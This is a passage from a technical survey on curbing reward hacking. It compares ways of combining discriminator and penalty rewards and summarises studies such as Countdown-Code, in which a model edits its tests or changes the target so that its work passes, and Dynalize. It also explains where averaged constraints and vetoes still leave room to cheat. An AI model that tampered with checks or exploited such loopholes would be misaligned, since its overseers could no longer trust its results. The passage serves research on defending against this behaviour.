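| Average | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| Average, with 0.05 inside the logarithm | 1.90 | 1.51 |
| Minimum | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Constraint, once its multiplier reaches 6.3 | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| Veto | 2.30 | 0 |

Under the minimum, the policy receives only the lowest of the rewards, so a high main score cannot make up for a low Done score. But a wrongly low score from any one discriminator also gives a good episode a low reward. If the Done Detector wrongly gave a finished episode a score of 0.1, the reward would be 0.11 under the minimum, compared with 1.20 under the average. Each additional discriminator adds another chance of such an error.

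A constraint sets a limit on gaming and lets the policy maximise the main reward within it. For the two episodes, let the cost be one minus the Done score, which is 0.1 for the honest episode and 0.9 for the gamed one, and let the average cost be at most 0.2. The policy maximises

main reward − λ × cost,

and after each update the multiplier λ changes by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α (average cost − 0.2)),

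where α is a step size. With α at 1 and λ starting from zero, an agent that games every episode raises λ by 0.7 per update. The honest episode becomes the better choice when λ passes 5.76, which happens at the ninth update. If the agent then switches entirely to honest episodes, the average cost falls below the limit and λ shrinks by 0.1 per update, so gaming pays again after six more.

In the long run, the best policy that this constraint allows still games one episode in eight, since 7/8 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.2. The limit applies to the average, so honest episodes that fall below it leave room for gamed ones. A limit of 0.1 would remove that room here, but real discriminators give honest episodes varying scores, and a limit that tight would also penalise finished episodes that happened to score 0.85.

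A veto cancels the main reward if the auxiliary score falls below a threshold, such as 0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Raising the Done score from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore adds no reward. The agent can still gain reward by pushing an unfinished episode's score just past the threshold, so a veto doesn't make a flawed detector safe. A veto can also leave an untrained agent with nothing to learn from, because its early episodes all get zero reward if they all score below 0.5.

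### A fixed penalty against an adjustable one

Żołna and colleagues tested only the equal average, so evidence about the other rules has to come from other systems. Those in the rest of this section train language and image models on preference rewards, which come from models of people's choices, or on task rewards, such as passing a test. They don't use adversarial imitation, so their results can't be used to predict how large an improvement would be in BabyAI. The arithmetic of combining scores still applies, because it depends only on the scores.

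*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed penalty with an adjustable constraint. Its method repairs a language model that has learned to game its preference reward. The method needs only the language model's responses from before and after preference training, not the original reward model.

It first trains a new reward model to pick out the later model's response from a set that also contains four responses by the earlier one. This resembles training a discriminator. With the strength of the usual penalty for departing from the earlier model set to 1, the ideal reward is

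R(x, τ) = log [π_after(τ | x) / π_before(τ | x)] + a constant for each prompt x,

where τ is a response and π_after and π_before are the probabilities that the two models give it. The reward is therefore high for whatever preference training made more common, good or bad.

Beigi and colleagues separate the good parts of this reward from the bad by breaking it into a sum of many small contributions. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each response with a few active features. They then examine responses known to be gamed. A feature counts as a gaming feature if it raises the reward on those responses and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restatement and unnecessary caveats.

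The reward now has a clean part and a gaming part, and the next step is to retrain the language model. One version uses only the clean part, and another subtracts a fixed multiple of the gaming part. The constrained version maximises the clean part while keeping the average gaming part below a ceiling, typically 10–20% of its original level. It uses a multiplier that follows the same kind of rule as λ above, which Beigi and colleagues compare to a thermostat.

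The table gives results from two tests. The first measures the gap, which is the learned reward minus a separate reward that stands in for true quality. The second measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

| Training | Gap | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| InfoRM, an earlier remedy | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Clean part only | 0.62 | 10.8% |
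| Fixed penalty | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Constraint | 0.45 | 8.8% |

Subtracting the gaming part worked better than ignoring it. The fixed penalty and the constraint did about equally well, so the main benefit of an adjustable multiplier is that nobody has to find the right penalty by trial and error, although someone still has to choose the ceiling and the step size. Beigi and colleagues write that the constraint guarantees gaming stays below the ceiling once training settles. As in the example with the two episodes, that guarantee applies to the average, so individual responses can still be gamed.

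Unlike the Done Detector, the method also requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of gamed responses, so someone must already know what the gaming looks like.

### A veto in image generation

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used a veto to train models that produce images from written prompts. Their main reward came from a model of people's choices between pairs of images, either the publicly available PickScore or their own model, trained on about five million votes from the Arena website. When they trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on either reward alone, the reward kept rising while the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. In particular, the images increasingly left out things specified in the prompt.

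They therefore added a faithfulness reward. A language model breaks each prompt into an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions, and a second model checks the image against them. Another checklist penalises unwanted additions, but only for prompts that call for strict adherence.

Ban and colleagues examined 205 of the resulting generator's remaining failures and found two recurring kinds. The generator added unrequested, garbled writing, and it drifted toward photographic realism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector question for each. The detector can answer the first from a single image, but for the second it compares the image with one that the original generator produced from the same prompt, because excessive realism is hard to judge from one image alone.

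Before combining the rewards, Ban and colleagues normalise each one by subtracting its average over the batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. If z is an image's normalised preference reward and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault, the reward after the veto is

z − v × max(0, z).

If an image contains garbled writing, a preference reward of 2 drops to 0, and a reward of −1 stays at −1. An image without a fault keeps its reward unchanged. The policy therefore can't increase its reward by making images more and more obviously free of writing, as it could if the absence of faults earned a bonus.

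To test this reasoning, Ban and colleagues compared the veto with a version that added the detectors' verdicts to the total as another reward. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, preferred the trained generator's images to the original generator's. A result of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Use of the detectors | Own preference model, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Own preference model, GPT | PickScore, GPT |
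|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| Added as a reward | 52.6 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Veto | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |

The veto beats the added reward by 9 to 17 points in every column. Adding the detectors as a reward left the generator worse than before training in three of the four columns. The veto also won on 791 prompts from a different collection, by 56.3% to 46.7%.

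But using the detectors as a veto does not beat leaving them out. The two versions score within about a point of each other in three columns, the veto version is behind in the fourth, and they tie on the other collection. The detectors seem to have changed which comparisons the generator won. Clean writing accounted for 9% of its wins with the veto and 3% without, and faithfulness for 16% with and 9% without. The generator with the veto also had more clear losses to the original, 234 compared with 204. The best results, 66.0% and 62.6% with Gemini as the judge, came from averaging the weights of the two trained generators. Each version was trained only once, so the small differences may be noise. The experiment is good evidence for using detectors as vetoes instead of bonuses, but only weak evidence that these detectors improved the images overall.

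A veto that applies everywhere can also penalize legitimate work, such as a realistic image that is supposed to look like a photograph. Ban and colleagues used a language model to select in advance which detectors applied to each prompt. Without this step, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 55.9% with their own preference model but barely changed with PickScore.

Normalisation comes before the veto, so the veto lowers a gamed image only to the batch average. That isn't always low enough, as the two invented episodes show, though this weakness isn't visible in the win rates. Suppose a batch of ten contains one gamed episode, three honest ones and six failures that earn 0.11 from the main discriminator. After normalisation, the honest episodes have a reward of 0.41, and the veto cuts the gamed one from 2.64 to 0, so honest behaviour earns more. If gaming spreads until the batch contains five gamed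 episodes, three honest ones and two failures, the high scores of the gamed episodes raise the average so much that the honest ones fall to −0.65. The veto still cuts the gamed ones only to 0, so gaming again earns more than honest behaviour.

This kind of veto is therefore safest when in place before gaming becomes common. Ban and colleagues trained their second generator separately from the first, with the veto active, and their faithfulness reward may also have favoured images produced without gaming. Applying the veto before normalising would avoid much of the problem, because cancelled rewards would no longer raise the average.

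### What a penalty needs to know

Both of those studies used a learned model to decide what counted as gaming. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can decide this exactly. A language model receives some numbers and a target, and has to combine all the numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals the target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. The reward depends on whether the test passes, but the model can edit both the test and the problem. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one model changed the target to 175, which it could make from those numbers.

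When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to game the test. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed its test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not gamed the test before, cheated in 96% of its final attempts.

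Khalifa and colleagues used that model to compare remedies. The penalty sets the reward at 1 for a real solution, 1 − p for a solution that passes only by cheating, and 0 for one that fails the test, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They also tried two prompts that forbade the model to tamper with the test, one more strictly than the other. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions explicitly describe the loophole, and the researchers remove that description after training in the hope that the cheating will disappear with it. Finally, they tried removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning.

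All of these methods brought cheating below 20%, but they had very different effects on the share of problems the model really solved. That share fell to zero with the strict prompt and settled near 40% with the milder one. With inoculation prompting, it fell at first and then partly recovered. With the penalties, it recovered and kept improving. Removing the cheating examples gave the best result, with about 78% of problems solved and almost no cheating.

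The penalties worked even though cheating still gets a reward of 0.25 to 0.75 and an honest failure gets nothing. This could happen if the model has to choose between an honest attempt and cheating before it starts. If it solves a share q of the problems it attempts honestly, its average reward is q for honest attempts and 1 − p for cheating, where p is the penalty. Honest attempts therefore give a higher reward when the model can solve more than a quarter of the problems with p at 0.75, or more than three-quarters with p at 0.25. This fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed cheating better.

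However, the model can also try honestly first and cheat only when it gets stuck, as the one that changed the target to 175 did. Once it is stuck, cheating scores 1 − p and failing scores 0, so cheating gives the higher score under all three penalties. Only a penalty of 1 or more would remove this incentive. A penalty of exactly 1 is a veto, since it gives a detected cheat the same score as a failure.

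Khalifa and colleagues also compared what each remedy has to know about the true outcome.

| Remedy | Information needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cheating examples | Whether each solution is really correct | Once, before training |
| Penalty | Whether the model edited the files | At every attempt |
| Rewarding only real solutions | Whether each solution is really correct | At every attempt |

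They recommend removing the examples if a one-time check is feasible, and using a penalty otherwise. Removing them resembles Oracle Filtering in BabyAI, except that Oracle Filtering needed its programmed check throughout training.

The last two rows are not sharply distinct. In Countdown-Code, an incorrect solution can pass the test only if the model has edited a file, so a program that detects such edits provides enough information for a penalty of any size, including a full veto. The distinction depends on whether a simple check catches every form of gaming in a task. Checking for edited files would not catch an agent that stops in front of a key, for example.

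The penalty also reduced gaming on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the untreated model gamed 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, mostly by writing the expected answers into the code. After training with the penalty in Countdown-Code, this fell to as little as 15%, and on a harder set it fell from 14% to 3%. Another language model identified the gaming in these tests, and its judgements agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human annotators. The comparison of remedies also covers only one model and one simple kind of cheating.

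### Why a fixed list of penalties goes stale

A penalty in Countdown-Code can stay the same throughout training because the ways to cheat are few and known. A preference model that judges free text can have any number of flaws, and a policy that loses reward for exploiting one may move to another. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), the list of penalties changes as the policy does. The method, called Dynalize, works as follows:

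1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses. It also receives their scores from the preference model and a label that shows whether each scored above or below the average for its prompt.
2. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring responses and writes a description of one. The habit must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and another check rejects it if an existing penalty already covers it.
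3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the whole list.
4. A penalty leaves the list when no response in a sample triggers it any longer.

The reward for a response is the preference model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty the response triggers. Avoiding a penalised habit earns no bonus, as with Ban and colleagues' veto.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on two tasks: replying to a patient as a counsellor and writing short stories. They measured real quality with a separate benchmark for each task. The table gives the best score during training and the average score over the last quarter of training.

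| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the preference model alone, quality peaked and then fell, although the preference score kept rising. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, quality held up much better, even though the final policies had lower preference scores.

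In the main results, the language model GLM 5.2 judged the counselling benchmark. It had also written the penalties, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when Baldo and colleagues had a different model, Kimi-K3, judge the same conversations, Dynalize still led by 4.05 to 3.59 late in training.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties, and their history shows why a list written in advance would have become outdated. Replies beginning with "Okay" multiplied under Dynalize too, until a penalty explicitly targeted the habit. Several rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, and their penalties were removed from the list. The most common habits never disappeared completely, so their penalties stayed. Many of these habits are also hard to predict because they are harmless in a single reply; opening with "Okay", for example, becomes a fault only when most replies do it.

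Baldo and colleagues also tried using the same discoveries to repair the preference model for counselling instead. They added about 15,000 new training pairs to the original 30,000, each with a preferred response that triggered no penalty and a rejected one that triggered at least one. When they trained a new policy on the repaired model alone, quality again rose and then fell while the preference score kept climbing. Dynalize did better with the repaired model too, and the penalties it generated this time were mostly different from the first set. Retraining had apparently closed some of the old loopholes but left others open.

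Every preferred response also had to score in the top quarter under the original preference model. This may have weakened the repair, because the new pairs could have passed on flaws that the penalties did not yet cover. The repaired model's accuracy on held-out choices was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before the repair, so this standard measure would not have revealed a difference in how easy the two models were to game.

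Dynalize can respond to a habit only after it has appeared in the responses, and checking each response against the list takes extra computation. A habit could also return after its penalty has been removed from the list. The penalty weight is fixed at 0.5, although the two preference models score on very different scales, with late averages of about 0.9 for counselling and 11 for stories. If a habit raised the preference score by more than 0.5, it would still increase the total reward after the penalty. An adjustable multiplier like the one in IR³ could raise the weight in such cases, but IR³ does not add new penalties as Dynalize does.

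### Combining discriminators that keep learning

In all these systems, the preference or task reward stays fixed while the policy trains. An adversarial discriminator keeps learning from the agent's new ways of gaming the reward, so nobody has to describe them in a penalty, but it also produces false negatives. Dynalize mostly avoids these because it penalises only responses with a named fault.

A changing discriminator also makes thresholds and minimums harder to use. The blank discriminator's score for a success ideally falls to 0.5 as the agent improves, so a veto with a threshold of 0.6 would start to cancel the reward for good episodes just as the agent mastered the task. Once the score reached 0.5, taking the minimum would cap the reward for any success at 0.69, however well the agent followed the instruction.

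The Done Detector suits a veto better because it can stay fixed. A designer could set its threshold before the agent's training begins, for instance so that 99% of held-out complete demonstrations pass. The designer could then run the detector on truncated versions of those demonstrations to measure how often the veto would let unfinished work through. Neither figure would cover mistakes that the expert never makes, so the designer would still need to check some of the agent's own episodes by hand.
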